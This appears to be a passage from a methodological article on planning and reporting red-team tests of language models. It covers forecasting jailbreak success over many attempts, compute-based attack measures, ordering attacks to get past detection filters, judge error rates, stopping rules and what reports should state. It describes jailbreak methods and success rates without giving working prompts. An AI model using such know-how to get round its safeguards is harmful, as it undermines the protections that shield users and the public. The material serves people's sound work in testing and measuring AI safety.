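The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success, was off by 12.04 points. It never overestimated the rate, because it treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

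Eight of the 12 true rates were above 90%, which leaves little room for a large error. The worst prediction was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which makes a model look safer than it is.

They also used 200 attempts per request to predict Budget@95% for three combinations. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The true budgets were all less than two and a half times the 200 attempts already made, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate predictions much further ahead would be.

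The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues suggest that the other three had too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. Requests that can never succeed are a particular problem because the basic formula's predicted success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. In the worked example, the formula puts Budget@95% at about 18,000 attempts, but if the model will never comply with a tenth of the requests, no number of attempts reaches 95%. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula with a separate share of unbreakable requests, but a small test can't measure that share well, because a request that fails 100 times could still have an almost 3% chance of success per attempt.

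A tester with a fixed budget can try more requests or make more attempts at each. With about 8,000 attempts, the average error was 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 attempts each and 2.15 for 159 requests with 50 each, so the split hardly mattered. With about 800 attempts, the best of three splits was 80 requests with ten attempts each, which gave an error of 2.98 points. (The paper labels these budgets 80,000 and 8,000, but multiplying requests by attempts gives a tenth of that.) Even 800 attempts can therefore give a useful forecast if the attack and the kind of request stay the same.

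### Forecasting behaviour that never appeared in the test

A company may test a model on a thousand requests before release, but users will then send it millions, some of them riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how risky the worst of the users' requests will be.

The method starts from each test request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be well above zero even if the tester has never seen the behaviour. The method takes the ten highest probabilities and fits a straight line between −log(−log *p*) and log *n*, where one request in *n* has a probability of at least *p*. This amounts to assuming that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

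Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have a probability *p* of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 1%. In base 10, −log *p* falls from 3 to 2, which is a factor of two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 1.33 and then 0.89, so the method predicts a probability of at least 4.6% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 requests and at least 13% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use the forecast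 to see that failures may occur after release even if the test found none.

Most of these experiments used very little compute per request because the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer in a single forward pass. But a model can word harmful instructions in many ways, and estimating the chance of any such answer takes repeated sampling. To do this, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, at least a million in total. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

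Small risks also add up. If each of 10,000 requests has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Forecasts can also help a tester decide how to spend the test budget. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who can generate many requests with one model or fewer with a model that costs 10 to 100 times as much. Forecasts from small trials picked the better option 63% of the time, not much better than the 54% from always choosing the option that was more often better. When the risk the two options would uncover differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

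### Counting compute instead of attempts

One attempt can take far more compute than another. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure *computational pressure*, the total number of operations an attack has performed by a given step, averaged over the test prompts. The total includes the operations of the target model, the judge and any model that helps with the attack, counted as in the section on costs. An attack stops at its first success, so prompts on which it succeeds early add little to the average.

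Plotting the success rate against this average gives a *risk-compute curve*. The curve reaches 50% at the compute needed for the attack to succeed on half of the prompts. They drew such curves for ten models, using a template attack, a gradient attack and one in which another model rewrites the prompt, with up to ten steps per prompt. The table shows some of the results on HarmBench.

| Target model | Attack | Success within 10 steps | Trillions of operations to reach 50% |
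| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion weights, before safety training | Template | 100% | 9 |
| Same | Gradient | 100% | 59 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Template | 99% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Template | 94% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Gradient | 99% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Gradient | 73% | 400 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Gradient | 36% | not reached |
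| Same, with extra safety training | Gradient | 67% | 189 |

The first two rows show most clearly that attacks with the same success rate can need very different amounts of compute. Both attacks broke every prompt, but the gradient attack took more than six times as much compute as the other to break half of them.

Reaching a 50% success rate with the gradient attack took 20 times as much compute on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one. Most of that increase comes from the model's size, since a model with 15 times as many weights needs about 15 times as much compute for every pass. The drop in success from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is harder to break with this attack. Against the template attack, the larger model was barely safer.

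Extra safety training made Qwen3 more vulnerable to the gradient attack, as the plain success rates already show. Under the rewriting attack, the original was safer at small compute budgets and the safety-trained version was safer at larger ones, so a test at a single budget would have missed the reversal. For the safety-trained model, the compute needed to succeed on half the prompts also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm.

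The totals themselves are less useful for planning a test, because several of those in the table can't include all the computation used for judging. By the paper's formula, a single verdict from its judge takes about 32 trillion operations, which is more than those totals.

### Comparing attacks under the same number of calls

Outside testers can't count the operations of a closed model because its size is secret. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead counts calls to the target model. Every attack requires these calls, testers can count them exactly, and providers limit them. The paper separately counts calls to any model that helps with the attack.

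A comparison of 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests limited each attack to 100 calls per request. Against Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that uses another model to search for better prompts had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack that tries random variations. After 100 calls, the random attack had succeeded on 96.0% and the search attack on 91.5%.

That final lead is only nine requests out of 200, so it could easily be chance, but the 17-point gap at five calls is too large for that. The results suggest that searching helps a tester who can make only a few calls, and that the advantage disappears with more. Random variation also doesn't require a second model.

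Unequal limits can produce much larger reversals. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, another open model, and found the first 32 points ahead of the second under their original settings. When they limited each attack to five answers per request, the first was 50 points behind. They also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole change.

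A tester can plan a budget from the average number of calls. Random variation stopped after an average of 27 calls per request on Llama-3.1-8B and 64 on GPT-4o, which it broke less often. For 200 requests, that is about 5,500 calls on Llama-3.1-8B and 12,800 on GPT-4o, both well below the limit of 20,000.

### Choosing which tests to try first

Many testers have a fixed library of attacks but too small a budget to try every attack on every request. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares ways of ordering 30 attacks, with at most five attempts at each of 100 requests. The table gives the share of requests for which an attack succeeded against GPT-5.2, with no added defence and with a filter that tries to detect harmful content.

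| Order of the tests | No added defence | Detection filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By past success rate | 77% | 19% |
| By past success rate, updated after each request | 78% | 25% |
| Chosen by a language model, updated after each request | 80% | 35% |

In random order, the same library broke only 19% of the requests on the undefended model. That figure appears to come from a single random order, and another might do better, but the 58-point gap is large. "Five attempts per request" therefore doesn't fully describe a test, because the same model can score 19% or 77% depending on which five attempts the tester makes.

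The past success rates came from 50 other requests, and they stopped being useful once the filter was in place. The attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten. A tester who kept the old order would have concluded that the filter cut the success rate from 77% to 19%, but trying the attacks in a better order still succeeded on 35% of the requests.

Updating the order of the tests from new results takes almost no computation. Having a language model choose the order used almost 12,000 tokens per request, compared with about 2,400 for the tests themselves on the undefended model. About 90% of the input to the model choosing the order came from a cache, which makes it cheaper, but when the target model is small, it could still cost more than the tests it saves.

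### What judging costs and what a cheaper judge changes

Every extra attempt produces another answer to judge. The example with 159 requests and 100 attempts each produces 15,900 answers. Having GPT-6-sol write them would cost about $40, and having it read them for judging would cost about $64, assuming the prices given earlier and token counts like those in Ehghaghi and colleagues' attacks.

Using a judge that needs less compute can drastically change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways. The method that needed the least compute was keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. For one attack, it gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model with 30 billion weights gave 2.7%. The researchers read the final answers from one target model and found that 31 of 50 had merely put the request into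 English. In the experiment with 100 repeats of each unaltered request, keyword matching gave 100% and the judge model 50%.

A small judge model can have the same problem. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) scored 12 million answers from one model with a 2-billion-weight judge and again with a 13-billion-weight judge. The small judge counted 4.4% of the answers as harmful, and the larger one counted 0.3%. On the 20 hardest prompts, the small judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers, and these errors made up almost all the successes it reported.

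False alarms accumulate over attempts just as real successes do. If the judge has a false alarm rate of 1.4% and its errors are independent, a request that the model always refuses has a 76% chance of counting as broken after 100 attempts. Missed successes matter less in a long test, because a later attempt may succeed and the judge may detect it.

Error rates can be far higher in practice. The combination of judges chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of the hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones, the best balance among the combinations its developers tried. The developers warn against treating the benchmark's unsafe-response rates as precise estimates and instead grade each system against a fixed reference.

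Using the same judge for everything doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because a judge's error rates can differ between models and between attacks (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). In an earlier study, for example, two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people check 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them (22%). Four other judges did little better than chance at telling the real successes from the false ones. The first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, leaving harder cases, so the four judges would score better on a full set of answers. But the flagged answers are the ones that determine a success rate.

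They correct for this by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. If the judge flags answers to 80% of requests as harmful and people confirm half of a random sample of those answers, the corrected rate is 40%. The tester needs a separate sample for each model and attack because precision varies between them. The correction does not count successes that the judge missed.

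A tester can combine a cheap judge with a better one. If the cheap judge reads all 15,900 answers and flags 5% of them, the better judge, GPT-6-sol, can check the roughly 800 flagged answers for about $3, instead of $64 for all of them. The test should continue until the better judge confirms a success, because stopping at a false alarm could miss a real success a few attempts later. Having the better judge check a random sample of the unflagged answers would give an estimate of how many successes the cheap judge misses.

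### When the adversary does something else

Both forecasting methods assume that later attacks will resemble those in the test. Feng and colleagues' α can change if the attack, model, judge or set of requests changes. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another with one attempt but better by the fifteenth. Their formula also treats attempts as independent, which doesn't fit an attacker who learns from each refusal. Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and they note that real adversaries may adapt.

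A better attack method can matter more than extra attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences. Attack success rates in the defences' original evaluations were near zero. Attacks designed with each defence in mind succeeded more than 90% of the time, which a curve fitted to the original attacks' results could not have predicted.

An adversary may also be able to afford many more attempts per request than the tester, because the adversary needs only one request to succeed. At GPT-6-sol's price for written tokens, 100,000 answers of 250 tokens cost $250. Making that many attempts at each of the 159 requests would cost the tester about $40,000, not including the cost of judging the answers. A provider can block accounts that send thousands of harmful requests, which may limit the adversary's attempts. If the model's weights are public, the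 adversary can run the model privately, and nobody can impose a limit.

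## When to stop testing and what to report

A tester who checks the most suspicious inputs first finds many errors early and fewer later. Eventually, checking the next input is likely to take more effort than it is worth. To find that point, the tester has to assign a value to both the check and the error.

### A stopping rule from cost and value

Suppose one label costs *c* and each error found is worth *v*. If *T* labels reveal *F* errors, then

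net value = *v* × *F* − *c* × *T*

Suppose a label costs *c* and finding an error is worth *v*. If the network is wrong on the next input with probability *p*, labelling that input changes the net value by *v* × *p* − *c* on average, so the label is worth buying as long as *p* is above *c*/*v*. At $1 per label and $20 per error, the tester should stop when *p* falls below 5%.

AdaStop, Shen and colleagues' method, applies this rule to inputs ranked by DeepGini score, with the network's least certain predictions first. The rule assumes that *p* keeps falling; otherwise, a tester could stop just before a stretch with more errors. The tester can't observe *p*, so AdaStop estimates it as the share of errors among the last 20 labeled inputs.

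In the main experiment, a network misclassified 1,196 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures (the paper calls these errors "faults"). AdaStop stopped after 2,348 labels, by which point it had found 945 of the errors (79%). With *c* = 1 and *v* = 20, the net value was 20 × 945 − 2,348 = 16,552. Labelling all 10,000 pictures would have given 20 × 1,196 − 10,000 = 13,920.

The saving is in labels only, since the network had already run on all 10,000 pictures.

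### Why AdaStop stopped too early

With 20 labels, the estimated error rate can only be 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. The only value below 5% is zero, so a 5% threshold and a 1% threshold both mean stopping after 20 correct predictions in a row.

Shen and colleagues found that all their thresholds from 1% to 5% stopped testing at the same label, which they attributed to sharp drops in the error rate. The window size explains this even without such drops. It also means that a tester who values an error at $100 runs the same test as one who values it at $20, although the rule is supposed to make the first tester continue for longer.

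Twenty correct predictions in a row are weak evidence that errors have become rare. A network that is wrong on 20% of inputs will produce such a run after about 430 labels on average, and one that is wrong on 12% will do so after about 100.

The paper's trial with a random order fits this calculation. The error rate stays near 12%, more than twice the break-even rate, so the tester should label everything. AdaStop stopped after about 110 labels on average and found about 14 errors, for a net value of roughly 170, compared with 13,920 for labeling everything.

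Shen and colleagues also tried rules that stop later in the ranked list. The numbers of labels and errors below are calculated from the percentages and net values they report.

| Stopping point | Labels | Errors found | Error rate since the previous row | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 correct in a row (default) | 2,348 | 945 | 40% | 16,552 |
| Default plus a short waiting period | 2,761 | 1,021 | 18% | 17,659 |
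| 50 correct in a row | 3,288 | 1,078 | 11% | 18,272 |
| 100 correct in a row | 5,605 | 1,181 | 4% | 18,015 |
| End of the list | 10,000 | 1,196 | 0.3% | 13,920 |

Waiting for 50 correct predictions in a row before stopping found 133 more errors than the default, using 940 more labels. Of those extra labels, 14% revealed an error, almost three times the break-even rate, so the default stopped too early by its own standard. Even a fixed budget of half the suite did better than the default, with a net value of about 18,400.

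A window of 50 labels stopped at the same place as AdaStop, so the lull there was real. But it was short, and a window of 100 continued past it to about 3,320 labels and found 90% of the errors. Shen and colleagues recommend a window of 20, but a window of several times *v*/*c* labels would work better, or about 100 for a 5% threshold and 500 for a 1% threshold.

### Giving up on a request

The same rule can limit computing if *c* includes the cost of a run. For repeated attacks on a language model, the beta distribution from the previous section supplies *p*. If a request has survived *n* attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is

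*p* = α / (α + β + *n*)

With α = 0.4 and β = 10, the success rate within 100 attempts is about 60%. At the prices used earlier, one attempt costs about 0.65 cents, including the judge. If learning that a request can be broken is worth $5, the threshold is 0.13%, and the tester should stop after about 300 failed attempts. If it is worth $50, the tester should continue to about 3,000.

The tester will still spend too many attempts on any requests that can never succeed.

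### How many errors remain

The run of 50 looks best in the table, but Shen and colleagues could see this only because they already had every label. People who compile systematic reviews of research have studied a very similar problem for longer. They may have thousands of abstracts to read, ranked by software for likely relevance, and they want to stop before the end without missing many relevant ones.

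Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, simulated stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row on 21 collections of documents. This saved 41% of the reading on average, but in 39% of runs the readers had found less than 95% of the relevant documents. In the worst 5% of runs, they could have found as little as 53%, according to Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*.

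No single run length suits every collection. In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) ran 35,000 simulated screenings on five collections and measured the longest gap between two relevant documents. The gap averaged 2% of the collection in one case and 31% in another.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose checking a random sample of whatever is left. A tester who stopped after 50 correct predictions in a row would have found 1,078 errors and have 6,712 pictures left. Suppose the tester labels a random 300 of these and finds five more errors. If the 1,083 errors found were less than 80% of the total, the 6,712 pictures must have contained at least 276. A random 300 would then include about 12, and the chance of seeing five or fewer is under 2%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the search has found at least 80% of the errors. (The true share was 90%.)

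This assurance requires extra reading. In the simulations, the method saved an average of only 15% of the reading, but it missed the 95% target in only about 3% of runs.

The sample shows how many errors remain, but it doesn't show whether to continue down the list. When AdaStop stopped, 3.3% of the remaining pictures were errors, which is below the break-even rate, but the error rate among the next 413 pictures in the ranking was 18%.

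Sampling is also least efficient when relevant items are rare. One of the collections had 47 relevant documents among 5,999. After the readers had found 45 of them, 5,029 documents were left. To be confident of having found 95% of the relevant documents, the readers had to rule out that three or more remained. They would have had to draw about 3,200 documents at random and find none relevant.

### Rare and severe failures

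AdaStop gives every error the same value. This may be reasonable for CIFAR-10, but a driving system that confuses two kinds of lorry makes a much less serious error than one that fails to detect a child. DeepGini also ranks confident errors last, so the 251 errors that AdaStop left were mostly ones the network made with fairly high confidence.

A tester could give severe failures a higher value:

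expected value of the next test = (chance of a minor error × its value) + (chance of a severe failure × its value)

Suppose a test costs $1, and the chance that it finds a minor error, worth $20, has fallen to 2%. Minor errors then add only 40 cents to the test's expected value, so on their own they don't justify more testing. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a failure that would cost $1 million, that adds $100, and the tester should continue. The last 20 labels, or even the last 2,000, are too few to distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance from zero, so the decision depends almost entirely on guesses about the severe failure's probability and cost.

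Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts instead from the cost of releasing an unsafe model compared with the cost of an unnecessary delay. The test has to distinguish a harm rate of *p* from an acceptable rate half as high. If both are equally likely beforehand and an unsafe release is 100 times as costly as a delay, the tester needs evidence that makes the lower rate 100 times as likely as the higher one. When every test is clean, *n* tests multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by

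((1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*))ⁿ

This takes 915 clean tests if *p* is 1%, about 9,200 if it is 0.1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%. The cost ratio is still a judgement, but an error in it matters less than an error in *v*. A tenfold reduction in the ratio, from 100 to 10, only halves the number of tests, while a tenfold change in *v* changes AdaStop's intended threshold tenfold.

Some testers care more about finding new kinds of failure than more examples of old ones. *STADS* (2018), a framework for testing ordinary software with automatically generated inputs, estimates the chance that the next input will reveal something new. One of its tools, the Good–Turing estimator, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of inputs tested. If 1,000 random attacks reveal 40 kinds of failure and 12 of these occurred only once, the chance that the next attack reveals a new kind is about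 1.2%. If a new kind is worth $500 and an attack costs $1, continuing is worthwhile because the next attack has an expected value of about $6.

Like the forecasts in the previous section, this estimate applies only while new inputs come from the same source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly if the testers had limited access or resources.

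### What a report should state

Readers can't judge a test that stopped early unless they know how it stopped. If Shen and colleagues had reported only 945 errors in a suite of 10,000, a reader might have put the network's accuracy at 90.6%. Its true accuracy was 88.0%, because the unlabeled pictures contained another 251 errors.

Reports often omit the stopping rule or the exact counts behind a result. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 research reviews that had excluded documents without anyone reading them, and 57 of those reviews did not state their stopping rule. Kaur looked at nine public documents on the safety of leading AI models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests.

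The table shows what a report on a small jailbreak test could state, with invented results.

| What to state | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose and system | Resistance to a known attack before release; model version, settings and active filters |
| Inputs and how the tester chose them | 200 requests, drawn at random from 1,000 |
| Attempts and stopping rule | Up to 100 per request, ending at the first answer the judge flags; 15,200 calls in total |
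| Repeats | The whole test ran once |
| Judge | A named model flagged answers to 60 requests; people read all 60 and confirmed 51 |
| Result | 25.5% of requests broken, 95% interval 20% to 32% |
| Cost | $38 for the tested model, $61 for the judge, two hours of human checking |
| Left untested | 800 requests, other attacks, long conversations, and further attempts at the nine requests that ended with a false alarm |

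The number of failures and the number of tests must be counted in the same unit. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. As Kaur points out, the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't say how many of those were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that can draw a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

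A report should also state how many of the inputs are variations of each other. If each template has *m* variations and the results within a template have a correlation of ρ, the number of inputs counts for only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1, a test with 520 prompts is worth about 153.

If an attack finds nothing, the reader also needs to know whether it could have found anything. Kaur recommends trying it on a model known to have the problem. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the attack instead succeeds on 85% of safe models, the factor is only 1.5. Estimating either rate takes extra runs, so in a small test, the testers may have to leave the rates out and say so.

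Official guidance recommends recording much of the same information. *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests of language models' abilities. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The document advises testers to balance the number of items and trials against the budget, and to record what they changed in the procedure, why, and how it affected the results. It says it is still an open question whether versions that need less computing count as good practice. Until someone settles that question, a tester who uses a shortened benchmark should report doing so and give evidence that the short version works.

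In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) adds conflicts of interest to the list of things to report. It also advises against publishing details that would help people misuse a model, such as working jailbreaks. Testers can share those with the developer or a government institute instead. The number of attempts, the cost and the judge's error rate are of little help to an attacker, so there is rarely a security reason to leave them out.

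### Reporting a score at more than one budget

A single score also depends on how much the tester let the system spend. Consider two agents with these success rates:

| Spending per task | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | 55% | 75% |

Reporting the *score at a given expenditure* shows A ahead at $1 and B ahead at $100. Reporting the *expenditure at a given score* shows that both need $10 to reach 50%. B needs between $10 and $100 to reach 70%, and A has no figure because it never reached that score.

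The score at a given cost is more useful to a company that knows its budget per task. The cost of reaching a given score is more useful for judging misuse, because it shows what an attacker would have to pay. Either measure can mislead if the tester reports it for only one conveniently chosen cost or score.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised the score by about 12 percentage points on average. The size of this gain is uncertain because the experiment used only 12 of the problems. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, increasing the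 limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million also added about 12 points.

More tokens did not help on every test. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, nearly doubling the usual limit of 16 million tokens raised the score by only 0.3 points.

Scores depend on the test procedure as well as the compute budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15 points when the models were told whether each submitted answer was right, and 8 points when they weren't. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the procedure and the full curve of performance against compute, especially when comparing older and newer models, since the newer ones usually gained more from large budgets.

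A tester can plot the whole curve of success rate against budget without extra runs by recording how many tokens each run at the largest budget had used when it first succeeded. This works less well if the agent is told its budget, because an agent given $100 may start differently from one given $1. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the tester should report that.

### Paying once for the same test

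Good records also save money for the next tester. Hugging Face describes a company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run overlapping tests on the same models. They can't build on each other's work because most publish only a total score.

Researchers can reuse a model's results and full answers for each item. To compare a new model with an old one on the same questions, they have to run only the new one. To shorten a benchmark, they can use the old results to choose the questions, which would avoid about $7,200 of initial runs for the six agent benchmarks discussed earlier. They can also grade old answers again with a better judge without rerunning the model. For PaperBench, grading stored attempts with the smaller judge would avoid about 86% of the cost of a new test.

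Hugging Face estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. This estimate is hard to verify. For agents, reuse would save about as much as the low end of what the mid-difficulty filter saves, but without dropping any tasks.

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, created a common format and a public collection for test results. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 total scores for over 22,000 models. They estimate that running the tests again would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without counting tests of agents or repeated runs.

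Many of the records lack the details a second user needs. Averaged over the 31 formats in the collection, only 23% of entries gave the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the same share gave the limit on answer length. These omissions matter because differences in test setup can change scores substantially. Different testers reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same LLaMA model on MMLU because they used different testing software.

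Item-level files make such discrepancies easier to trace. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the official one. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for Pythia contained empty answers, which had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. A reader who saw only the total would have concluded that Pythia was slightly worse than it is. But the format makes item-level files optional, so many entries still contain only a total.

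If a tester publishes every question, developers may train later models on them, and the test will no longer measure how a model handles new questions. ISED therefore advises keeping a large part of a test set private. The tester can still publish the result for each question under a code number. Anyone with authorised access to the questions can then compare a new model with one already tested, question by question, without paying to run the older model again.
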